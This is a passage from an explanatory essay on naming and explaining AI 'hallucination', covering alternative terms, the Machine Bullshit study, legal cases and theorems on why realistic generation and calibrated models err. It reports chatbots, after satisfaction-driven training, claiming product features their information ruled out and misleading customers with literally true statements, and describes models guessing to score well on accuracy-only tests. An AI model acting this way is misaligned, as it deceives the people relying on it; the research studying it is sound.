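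Bergstrom and Ogbunu recommended the word "bullshit" for chatbots in 2023, and the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made a longer case for it in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). Both used the word as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, to mean speech produced with indifference to the truth. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter only wants to make an impression, and what he says may be true. *ChatGPT is bullshit* distinguishes soft bullshit, which is mere indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also misleads the audience about the speaker's aims.

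On this view, "hallucination" wrongly suggests that a chatbot normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. Hackaday, summarising the philosophers' paper, complains that the word likens the program to a young child or a person with dementia. "Bullshit" also covers answers that happen to be right, so it is consistent with the objection that all the output comes from one process.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure the indifference. Their Bullshit Index compares two numbers for each statement. One is the model's internal belief, $p$, which they took from the probability the model gave to an answer in a multiple-choice question. The other is its explicit claim, $y$, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The index is

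$$\mathrm{BI}=1-|r|,\qquad r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the model's average belief in the statements it asserts and in those it denies, $\sigma_p$ is the spread of its beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it asserts.

Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the index is about 0.01. If it asserts the first and last and denies the other two, its average belief is 0.5 both for the statements it asserts and for those it denies, so its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs and the index is 1. A model that denied everything it believed and asserted everything it didn't would again score about 0.01, which agrees with Frankfurt, since a consistent liar is not indifferent to the truth.

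The researchers tested chatbots as sales assistants in a virtual shop where the customer could see only a product's price. In each of 3,600 scenarios, the information given to the chatbot confirmed that the product had the feature the customer wanted, ruled it out, or did not mention it. The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that makes highly rated answers more likely. In this study, the training rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction.

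| What the model's information showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta. After the training, the evaluators gave more than 80 per cent of its answers top marks, but the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues concluded that the training had mainly reduced how faithfully the model reported the facts, rather than how accurately it represented them.

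The index can't quite establish that. If the model in the example above asserts its first three statements and denies only the last, its claims still follow the order of its beliefs perfectly, yet the index rises from 0.01 to 0.35. Some of the rise in the shop may therefore reflect a lower threshold for saying yes. The researchers' data fit this reading, because the training increased assertions most where the model's belief was low. A lower threshold can still mislead customers, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model's claims no longer depend on its beliefs.

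A stronger reason for having the word is paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. In one of the study's examples, an assistant says "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns" and leaves out the high risks. No definition of hallucination covers that sentence, since nothing in it is false. After training, paltering harmed people's choices in the shop more than any of the other three forms studied, including claims without evidence. Its estimated effect on how well the purchase served the buyer was −0.49 before training and −0.89 after.

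People found these categories hard to apply. Agreement among human raters was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study relied on another language model as the judge, which matched the majority of raters 70 to 90 per cent of the time. That majority is a weak standard because the raters barely agreed, but the judge matched it every time at least 80 per cent of them did agree.

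The study also poses a problem for some of the word's supporters. Bergstrom and Ogbunu argue that a chatbot has no beliefs in any meaningful sense, but the index only makes sense if the chatbot has something like a belief to disregard. The index was also lower before the feedback training, so the degree of indifference depends on how a company trains its model. Pearson, who considers bullshit "the nature of the beast", does not allow for that.

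Liang and colleagues at first treat hallucination as one form of bullshit, but later separate bullshit hallucinations from honest mistakes, in which the model asserts something false that it "believes". Replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit" would therefore leave those mistakes without a name.

### Confabulation

Doctors have proposed replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation", the neurological term for a false account that a patient produces without intending to deceive, often to fill a gap in memory. Joseph Thornton, a psychiatrist at the University of Florida, recommended it in a 2023 letter to JAMA Internal Medicine. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, he thought it was closer to clinical usage and less stigmatising to people who experience hallucinations. He described confabulations as fabricated but "usually logically generated semantic statements", and gave citations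 of nonexistent references as an example.

"Confabulation" describes the form of the error better than its rivals, because an invented citation is a statement and involves no false perception. The word also suits the Michael Batkin experiment, in which the model lacked the facts and filled the gap with invented ones once its refusal was switched off.

Thornton was responding to an article by Teva Brender, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, who agreed that medicine should abandon "hallucination" but doubted that "confabulation" was much better. Saying that a program does not intend to deceive suggests that it could intend to, which again attributes goals and perhaps sentience to it. The argument from stigma is also weak, because real patients confabulate too. And the word does not suit the sales assistant, whose output contradicted the facts it had been given.

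### A mirage needs an observer

Anna Mills, who teaches writing at the College of Marin in California, asked for alternatives on Twitter in December 2023 and collected more than 80. She gave each a score from 0 to 3 on seven criteria. Mills published the results as a spreadsheet, from which these rows come:

| Term | No intent | No conscious experience | Signals untruth | Reflects training patterns | More than copying | Easy to understand | Catchy | Total |
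|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mirage | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 86% |
| Hallucination | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 76% |
| AI mirage | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 71% |
| Confabulation | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 71% |
| Bullshit | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 67% |

Mills and Angell chose "AI mirage" and argued for it in *Are We Tripping? The Mirage of AI Hallucinations* (2025), although it scored lower than "hallucination" and got the same marks as "AI oopsy" in every column. "Data mirage" tied with "misprediction" for the top score, but they dropped "data" because people might think the fault lay in the data. Mills also said on the podcast that they came to value how "mirage" puts human judgement at the centre, a quality missing from her original criteria.

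The best argument for "mirage" is that it accounts for the reader's mistake as well as the false output. A desert produces a mirage under certain physical conditions, without any mind being involved, and a person then mistakes it for water, much as Schwartz took *Varghese* for a real case. The other terms leave out the reader, although most of the harm depends on what the reader does next.

The comparison fails because a mirage is real light that an observer misinterprets, whereas *Varghese* would be a fake case even if no one had believed in it. Mills also objects that "hallucination" makes the fault sound curable, as though the program could take medication. But the fault is partly curable, as Facebook found when it let a chatbot search the internet. "Mirage" may mislead in the other direction by suggesting that the fault is permanent, and it too gives companies an excuse, because nobody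 is responsible for a mirage.

### "Undesirable output"

The linguist Emily Bender has long objected to "hallucination" for two reasons. Zimmer (2024), in *Slang Sense of "Catfishing"*, a post to a language mailing list, quotes her as saying that the word wrongly suggests a model has "perceptions and experiences", and that it makes light of a serious symptom of mental illness. Her alternative was once "synthesized ungrounded text", which Zimmer thought might be a mouthful.

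Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, extend the complaint to almost all of the field's vocabulary. They object to saying that a system "makes up" facts, makes "mistakes" or even answers questions. They cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned in 1976 that a researcher who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could show that it understood anything. Bender and Inie want writers to describe what people use a system to do, and to say what it is "good for" instead of what it is "good at".

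By that standard, "bullshit" and "confabulation" fail along with "hallucination", since both describe things people do. Bender and Inie instead propose "undesirable output", which assumes nothing about the machine and raises the useful question of who finds the output undesirable. They followed their essay with a guide to writing about AI without human-like terms, which the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 published on 25 June 2026.

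Whether an output is undesirable depends on who judges it, and that may be the wrong person. *Varghese* was exactly the output Schwartz wanted, and a truthful reply that no such decision existed would have disappointed him. "Undesirable output" also covers insults, instructions for making weapons and dull prose, and it omits what a reader of a fake citation most needs to know, which is that the case does not exist. "False" or "fabricated" would make that clear, and "false" requires no more assumptions about the machine than "undesirable" does.

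It is uncertain how much harm the human-like words do. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) cites many studies in which seeing an AI system as human-like affected people's trust in it, reliance on it and willingness to tell it sensitive things. Some of those effects come from giving an assistant a name and a personality. Vocabulary plausibly matters too, but these effects are not evidence about the word "hallucination", which also signals that the system gets things wrong.

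### Whether the word excuses companies

The most serious charge against "hallucination" is that the word protects the companies that sell chatbots. The journalist Naomi Klein made this charge in a 2023 article titled "AI Machines Aren't 'Hallucinating.' But Their Makers Are." In the passage Pearson quotes, she says that "architects and boosters of generative AI have settled on" the word to describe their machines' fallibility. She argues that it also feeds the industry's favourite myth by implying that the machines have minds, since only something with a mind can hallucinate.

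Marwala argues in the United Nations University article that the word shifts blame from developers to the program and makes a predictable failure sound like a charming quirk. Brookings similarly argues that saying a system "decided" something leaves responsibility less clear than saying a company configured, tested and released a model with known limitations. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* calls talk of hallucinations "misleading and potentially damaging".

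Pearson sympathised with Klein but was suspicious of how neatly her account matched his own politics. He thought it assumed that because the word is useful for marketing, somebody must have chosen it for that purpose. But Tait and Mjolsness were using the word in the 1980s, and neither was defending a chatbot. Pearson concluded that promoters of AI took advantage of a word already in use.

This answers a claim about who coined the word. But Klein, in the words Pearson quotes, says only that the industry "settled on" it, and a company can adopt an old word for a new, self-serving reason. Meta, for example, did warn users that Galactica's output might be unreliable, but it made the fault sound like a tendency of language models in general. The record supports Pearson on the word's origin but leaves open Klein's point about its later use.

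In the abstract of their 2026 paper, which appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni describe "hallucination" as a case of "strategic polysemy". The word has a narrow technical definition and a broader, human-like association, and it keeps both meanings in use. A speaker can impress the public with the broader meaning and retreat to the technical one when a specialist objects.

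In law, at least, the excuse has not worked reliably. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after the airline's chatbot invented a rule about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which is almost exactly the excuse Klein describes, and the tribunal rejected the argument. In May 2025 OpenAI won a defamation suit in Georgia over ChatGPT's false statement that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, but the judge ruled for the company because Walters had not shown negligence or actual malice.

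Using the word also doesn't commit anyone to the excuse. Willison quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed Charlotin's database for Stanford Law School in 2025. She wrote of court filings "containing AI hallucinations", many of them filed by people who could not afford a lawyer and had relied on free or cheap AI tools. She called it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed by them".

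## Why realistic detail and fluent answers come with error

Renaming false output would not make it rarer. Since 2017, researchers have proved several limits on how much missing detail a program can fill in without error, some for images and others for text. All of these limits rest on assumptions, and a program can avoid them where the assumptions don't hold, but the result is usually a blurrier picture or an unanswered question.

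### One missing pixel

Suppose a program has to restore a pixel that was equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), and the input gives no clue which it was. A common measure of error is squared error, the square of the difference between the answer and the truth. If the program answers grey (0.5), it is off by 0.5 either way, so its squared error is always 0.25. If it picks black or white at random, it is right half the time and off by 1 the other half, so its squared error averages 0.5.

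Grey is the more accurate answer, but no real pixel in this example is grey. Imagine an observer who sees one pixel, equally likely to be real or restored, and has to say which it is:

| Program's answer | Average squared error | How often the best observer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always grey | 0.25 | 100% |
| Always black | 0.5 | 75% |
| Black or white by coin toss | 0.5 | 50% |

Each answer from the always-black program looks like a real pixel, but the full set of answers doesn't look real because half of all real pixels are white. An observer who calls every black pixel restored and every white one real will be right three times in four. The observer can do no better than chance only when the program chooses by coin toss.

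Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, turned this conflict into a general theorem. Let $X$ be the original image, $Y$ the damaged or shrunken version that the program receives, and $\hat X$ the program's restoration. They compare two quantities:

$$\text{distortion}=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(X,\hat X)\big]\qquad\qquad\text{perceptual index}=d\big(p_X,\,p_{\hat X}\big)$$

Distortion is the average error between each restoration and its original, using some measure $\Delta$ such as squared error. The perceptual index is the distance $d$ between the distributions of real and restored images. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, even if every restoration shows the wrong person. A program could score zero by ignoring its input and returning a random photograph, much as the first stage of Mjolsness's network produced fingerprints from noise.

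The theorem concerns the best perceptual index that any program can reach while keeping its distortion at or below $D$:

$$P(D)=\min_{p_{\hat X|Y}}\; d\big(p_X,p_{\hat X}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(X,\hat X)\big]\le D$$

Blau and Michaeli proved that this curve never rises as $D$ grows, and that it is convex, meaning that it is steepest where distortion is lowest. A program on the curve can become more accurate only by becoming less realistic, and vice versa. If it is already very accurate, a small gain in accuracy requires a large loss of realism. The proof works for any measure of distortion, so researchers cannot avoid this tradeoff by choosing a different one. It does require a convex distance $d$, which most of the usual ones are, and an input that leaves some doubt about the original.

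For some combinations of images and damage, one answer is both the most accurate and the most realistic, so the theorem does not prove that the two goals conflict in every problem. But Blau and Michaeli also showed that when the most accurate method is unique, an arbitrarily small change in the problem can end this agreement.

The conflict is easiest to see when accuracy is measured by squared error. The most accurate restoration is then the average of all the originals that could have produced the input, weighted by probability, and the average of many sharp faces is a blurred one. Choosing the single most probable original avoids the blur but can erase the content, as Blau and Michaeli showed by adding blank pictures to a set of handwritten digits. Blanks made up one picture in eleven, while each drawing of a digit was one in 59,400. As they added more noise to the inputs, the most probable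 original was increasingly often a blank, so the digits disappeared, much like the white pixels in the always-black method.

### What realism costs

Perfect realism has a price, but for squared error the price has a ceiling. If $D_{\min}$ is the lowest average squared error that any method can achieve, Blau and Michaeli proved that a perfectly realistic method need have no more than $2D_{\min}$. The method that guarantees this is to pick one of the possible originals at random, in proportion to its probability. Write $x^*$ for their average. The true original and the program's pick are then two independent draws from the same set of possibilities, and both miss $x^*$ by the same amount on average, so

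$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat X-X\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|\hat X-x^*\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|X-x^*\|^2=2D_{\min}$$

The coin toss is this method applied to one pixel, and its error of 0.5 is twice the error of guessing grey. On the decibel scale that image researchers use, doubling the error lowers the score by 3 decibels.

Blau and Michaeli compared 16 super-resolution programs that enlarged photographs fourfold. No program was both highly realistic and highly accurate by any of the six measures of distortion they used. The most realistic programs had nearly twice the squared error of the most accurate ones. This agrees well with the theory, although comparing 16 programs can show only that none of them crossed the boundary, not where it lies.

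Realistic answers often don't require doubling the error. Suppose a brightness varies around its average in a bell curve with a variance of 1, and a camera adds noise with the same variance. The most accurate method halves each reading's distance from the average, which gives an error of 0.5 but bunches the answers too closely together. Picking randomly among the possible brightnesses spreads the answers correctly but raises the error to 1. Multiplying each reading's distance from the average by 0.71 also spreads the answers exactly like real brightnesses, with an error of only 0.59 and no randomness.

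There are also useful positions in between. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the whole curve for squared error and one particular distance, the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one would have to move the restored images to turn them into the real group. In the form that *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives, the lowest possible error at a perceptual distance of $P$ is

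$$D(P)=D^*+\big(\max\{P^*-P,\,0\}\big)^2$$

where $D^*$ and $P^*$ are the error and the perceptual distance of the most accurate method. For the single pixel, $D^*$ is 0.25 and $P^*$ is 0.5. A program can get halfway to realism by averaging grey with the result of the coin toss, so that it answers either dark grey (0.25) or light grey (0.75). This raises the error to 0.3125, a quarter of the full price. The best methods all blend the average with a realistic answer in this way, so an enlargement program could in principle offer a slider and let the user choose.

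This is consistent with Baker and Kanade's results, in which the enlarged faces were both sharper and closer to the originals than those produced by smooth interpolation. Interpolation used no knowledge of faces and was far from the boundary, so there was room to improve both sharpness and accuracy. Learning more about faces can still help a program that falls short of the boundary, but once the program reaches it, only a better input can improve both.

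### Realism and uncertainty

The theorem about distortion does not mention hallucination. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) use the word for realistic-looking details that are not in the ground truth. They set out to prove that such details become a bigger problem as restorations become more realistic.

What they analyse mathematically is uncertainty. They measure it by the entropy power of the restoration error, which is roughly how widely the error is spread once one knows the input. For an image with $d$ values, the uncertainty that the damaged input leaves about the original is

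$$N(X\mid Y)=\frac{1}{2\pi e}\,e^{\frac{2}{d}h(X\mid Y)}$$

where $h$ is the entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. No method can get below this inherent uncertainty. Their main theorem concerns $U(P)$, the smallest uncertainty that a method can have if its perceptual index is at most $P$:

$$\eta(P)\,N(X\mid Y)\;\le\;U(P)\;\le\;\eta(P)\,N(X_G\mid Y)$$

Here $X_G$ is a bell-curve version of the original with the same variances and correlations. The multiplier $\eta$ is close to 1 for very unrealistic restorations and rises to 2 for perfectly realistic ones, so perfect realism at least doubles the uncertainty. The exact formula for $\eta$ assumes that realism is measured by the Rényi divergence of order one half, but Cohen and colleagues conjecture that other measures give a similar result.

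Cohen and colleagues also use a stricter idea of realism. Blau and Michaeli compare all restorations with all real images, whereas Cohen and colleagues compare the possible restorations of one input with the possible originals of that input. In the camera example, multiplying the reading by 0.71 passes the first test but fails the second, because the program always returns the same brightness for a given reading, though several could have produced it. Only random picking passes both tests, and its uncertainty is 1, exactly twice the inherent 0.5.

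Under the strict definition, a program that always gives the same output for the same input has the minimum possible uncertainty, because it adds no randomness of its own. That would be true even of a program that answered every input with a sharp photograph of the same stranger, although it would be wrong about nearly everyone. The theorem therefore proves that this kind of realism requires randomness, but it does not measure how much of the detail is false.

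Another theorem connects the two trade-offs. If a method's errors average out to zero, its mean squared error per pixel is at least as large as its uncertainty, so realism that raises the uncertainty eventually raises the error too.

Cohen and colleagues tested a range of super-resolution programs, from older neural networks to diffusion models, on fourfold enlargements of a standard set of 100 photographs. No program combined high realism with low uncertainty. Among the best programs, modest gains in realism came with large increases in uncertainty, and uncertainty rose along with distortion. Experiments on filling in missing parts of pictures gave similar results.

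These results support the trade-off only indirectly. Entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images, so the researchers substituted an upper bound based on how the errors varied together. Several of the programs, including EDSR, always give the same output for the same input, so they all have the same uncertainty by the strict definition. The measured differences among them must come from the substitute. The experiments are evidence that realistic programs make larger and more varied errors, but they are weaker evidence that the programs satisfy this particular theorem.

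### Facts that appear once

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to match the distribution of real text, a goal similar to perfect realism. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, asked what follows if the model succeeds.

Kalai and Vempala's argument depends on calibration, which means that a predictor's probabilities match how often things happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast. For a model that generates text, they group statements by how likely the model is to produce them, and ask whether the average frequency of each group's statements in real text matches that probability.

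They apply this to arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, which a reader who missed that sentence could not deduce from other people's lunches. But the sum of two numbers is systematic, so a model that has learned addition can get a sum right without having seen it before. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication date of *The Shining* as another arbitrary fact, since no rule required it to be 1977.

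To estimate how much of this material a model has never seen, Kalai and Vempala use a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds and 50 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about 50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent. Similarly, the share of training facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how often a new piece of real text will contain a fact missing from the training data.

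A calibrated model has to produce unseen statements about that often. It cannot tell which of them are true, and there are far more false lunches than true ones, so nearly all the unseen statements it produces will be false. The simplest version of the bound, which holds with at least 99 per cent probability, is

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

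where $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts that appear once and $n$ is the number of training documents. If half of the statements about lunches appear once, a calibrated model should get about half of its own statements about lunches wrong. Kalai and Vempala also describe a simple, impractical program that is nearly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than $\widehat{MF}$, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum in general.

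The argument assumes easier conditions than real life. The training text contains no errors, each document has at most one fact, the world does not change, and no user asks a misleading question. These assumptions strengthen the argument, because hallucination appears even without those causes. But the argument also assumes that the facts are "regular", which favors the result. In the strictest form, this means that all unseen statements look equally likely to be true. If Alexa eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn her habit and do better. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without some such assumption about probabilities, hallucination is no longer guaranteed once the training collection is large enough compared with the number of possible statements.

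The bound also does not explain the most famous hallucinations. Articles and books tend to appear in many lists, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must invent references to them. The same should apply to published decisions of federal appeals courts, which other courts and lawyers cite. ChatGPT's invention of *Varghese* therefore needs another explanation, perhaps that a model of limited size cannot store every citation it has seen. Nor does the bound apply to translations and summaries, because a program can in principle check its output against the source and discard anything unsupported.

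Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, studied experimentally how rare facts, miscalibration and hallucination affect one another. The strength of the effect varied considerably with the type and size of the model and with the data, so they drew only qualitative conclusions. The formula alone is therefore not a reliable way to estimate a real chatbot's error rate.

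### From lunches to birthdays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". They compared generating a true statement with an apparently easier job, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the second job if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues then proved that

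$$\text{generation error}\;\ge\;2\times\text{classification error}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

In this formula, $\mathcal V$ is the set of valid statements, $\mathcal E$ is the set of plausible errors, and $\delta$ is a simple measure of miscalibration. If a model cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones, it cannot reliably generate true ones. The same reasoning covers failures unrelated to rare facts. An old kind of model that uses only the previous two words to predict the next has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "out of" when the pronoun came earlier, so it gets half of such sentences wrong however much text it is trained on.

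$\delta$ should be small after pretraining. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements it considers likely, scaling those probabilities down would improve its training score, and training tends to make such easy improvements. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before it was trained with reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, which fits this explanation.

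For birthdays, the 2025 bound is much stronger than the 2023 one. Every true birthday has 364 false alternatives, so the third term in the 2023 bound is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound guarantees no minimum error rate. The corresponding term in the 2025 bound is 2/364. Under that bound, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in 100 million training examples appear just once, a perfectly calibrated model must give false birthdays at least 18 per cent of the time.

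### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, companies train their models to be more helpful and truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist despite this training partly because of how people grade the results.

Suppose a test covers the birthdays of 3,650 people, and a model has no information about any of them. If the model names a date each time, each answer has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so it will give about 10 correct dates and about 3,640 false ones. If it always answers "I don't know", it will give no false dates. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, so guessing would score about 10 points and answering "I don't know" would score zero.

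On any question graded this way, whatever a test-taker believes, some answer has a better chance of earning credit than "I don't know," which earns none. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but might still rate such a reply below a passable answer that contained hallucinations.

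Their remedy is an old one from school exams. The question states a confidence level $t$, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model with probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ at one half, an error costs one point, and the birthday guesser ends up with about −3,630. For blind guesses at birthdays, any penalty above 1/364 of a point would be enough. A model with a 60 per cent hunch is harder to deter. It should answer when $t$ is 50 per cent and abstain when it is 75 per cent, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the penalty.

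OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and almost never abstained. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by correct answers puts the older model slightly ahead. If the test deducted a point for each error, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

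In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. This reduced all four models' errors but also their correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

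The mathematics proves which strategy earns the most points, but not how much of a real chatbot's behaviour comes from developers trying to maximise those points. The researchers did not test this by training two models under different grading rules. The newer OpenAI model is also a reason for caution, since it learned to abstain on about half of the questions while the usual tests still penalised abstaining. Incentives probably slow the adoption of safeguards, but they evidently don't prevent it.

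### Blurring and abstaining

Image programs and language models can both avoid invention by hedging, but the usual scores reward hedging only in images. If a pixel is equally likely to be black or white, grey has a lower expected squared error than a random choice between the two, so an image program trained for accuracy learns to blur. If pixels were instead marked right or wrong, grey would always score zero and the random choice would get half marks on average. Chatbot tests are usually marked this way, so a language model rewarded for accuracy learns to guess.

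Viewers can see that a blurred image lacks detail, as they can with a heavily compressed JPEG, and the image is still informative. A blurred portrait may show the hair colour but not the eyelashes. Text has no direct equivalent. If a test scored birthdays by the squared error in days, the safest guess for a stranger would be about 2 July, the middle of the year. Like a grey pixel in a blurred image, that date is an average of the possibilities, but no reader would recognise it as a hedge, because plenty of people were born on 2 July.

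A language model can hedge by giving a vague answer. "Sometime in autumn" is useful if the model has information that supports only that much, but Kalai and colleagues note that the usual grading discourages such answers as well. Otherwise the model has to abstain, which is clearer than a vague answer but omits any partial information it has.

### Whether some error is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala's bound applies to calibrated models, and a company can give up calibration. In their original paper, despite its title, they warned against concluding that chatbots will always hallucinate, as headlines have done from this kind of research. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues described a program that never hallucinates. It looks up some answers in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and answers everything else with "I don't know". Such a program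 would be a poor model of human writing, but most people who ask a chatbot a question want a true answer rather than a typical one.

According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), the computer scientist Ziwei Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can avoid hallucination on all inputs. They defined hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a function that gives the correct answers. The proof shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but not that a model must state a falsehood when it could decline to answer.

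Abstention only partly solves the problem, because a chatbot that always abstains is useless. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore treats the problem as one of coverage, or how many questions a system can answer while guaranteeing that it is never wrong. The database with a calculator has perfect accuracy but tiny coverage. To do better, a chatbot has to identify which of its answers are reliable, but the internal signals researchers have found so far respond to whether a name is familiar, not whether an answer is reliable. Web search raises coverage, but when a search finds nothing, the usual grading still rewards a guess.

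Another line of research treats generation as a game in which the program cannot abstain. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings. An opponent secretly chooses one language from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each, the program must produce a string the opponent has not yet shown, and it makes an error if that string is not in the chosen language. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that a program can eventually stop making errors if the collection is countable, meaning one could number its languages 1, 2, 3 and so on.

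*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, July 2026) allows errors to continue forever and limits only how often they occur. Panigrahi and colleagues found collections for which no program can ever stop making errors, but some program can make them so rarely that their share of all outputs falls towards zero. For example, errors at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would never end, but there would be only 1,000 of them in the first million steps, or 0.1 per cent. Other collections require a higher error rate, and for every rate above zero they constructed a collection for which that rate is the lowest a program can achieve. For some collections, an opponent can prevent the program from ever producing a correct string.

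This result comes closer than any of the other theorems to showing that invention requires error, since the program has to keep producing something new and cannot decline. But it does not apply to countable collections. For those, a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Fan Wei eventually stops making errors and still produces at least half of the language, the most that any algorithm can guarantee when it may not repeat the opponent's examples. The languages that computer programs can define form one countable collection, because all possible programs can be listed in order. A collection that makes endless errors unavoidable must therefore include languages that no program can define.

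## How image restoration came to count its own inventions as errors

Realistic but wrong detail may not matter in a film, but it does in a medical scan. Researchers who restored scans used learned priors, as Baker and Kanade had, and some began to call the invented detail "hallucinated" because it was wrong.

### Tumours that came from the training data

Joseph Paul Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, studied programs that convert one kind of MRI image into another. An MRI scanner can take several kinds of image of the same brain, including FLAIR and T1, which show tissue with different contrast. If a program could turn one into the other, a hospital might get both from a single scan.

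Their main example was CycleGAN, a method that trains two networks against each other. One network, the translator, turns FLAIR pictures into T1 pictures. The other learns to tell the translated pictures from real T1 pictures, and the translator learns to fool it. Suppose half of the FLAIR pictures show a tumour but none of the real T1 pictures do. Any translated picture with a tumour is then easy to identify as fake, so the translator learns to remove tumours. If 80 per cent of the real T1 pictures show a tumour instead, the translator has to add one to at least 30 of every 100 pictures to match them.

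CycleGAN has a safeguard, but it does not guarantee that a tumour stays visible. A second network translates the picture back, and training penalises any difference from the original. The first network's output can carry the information needed for this reconstruction in a form that viewers cannot see, so the penalty can be low even when the tumour has disappeared from view.

The researchers used 1,700 slices from a synthetic set of brain scans, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They trained 11 versions of CycleGAN, changing only the share of T1 training images with tumours, from 0% to 100%. As this share rose, more of the translated test images appeared to show a tumour, and the researchers wrote that they could "cure cancer (in images) and cause cancer (in images)".

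They trained another 22 programs on matched pairs of pictures. Half were also trained to produce pictures that a second network would classify as real, and their errors still varied with the share of tumours. The other half were trained only to minimise the pixel-by-pixel difference from the true T1 picture. These were the least affected, although they could not reproduce tumours if their training pictures contained none.

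The exact counts are rough, because the training sets were deliberately extreme and a network that was right only 80 per cent of the time, rather than a doctor, looked for the tumours. But the pattern is what one would expect from a program that has to make its pictures, as a group, resemble the training set. Cohen, Luck and Honari advised against giving such pictures to doctors to interpret. They did not object to using them, like Hariharan and Girshick's invented birds, as extra training data for other programs, where nobody would mistake a picture for a record of a patient.

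### False vessels in faster scans

MRI scans are slow because the scanner collects its measurements one line at a time. Each line records how strong certain wave patterns are in the picture. Collecting fewer lines shortens the scan, but a program then has to supply the rest.

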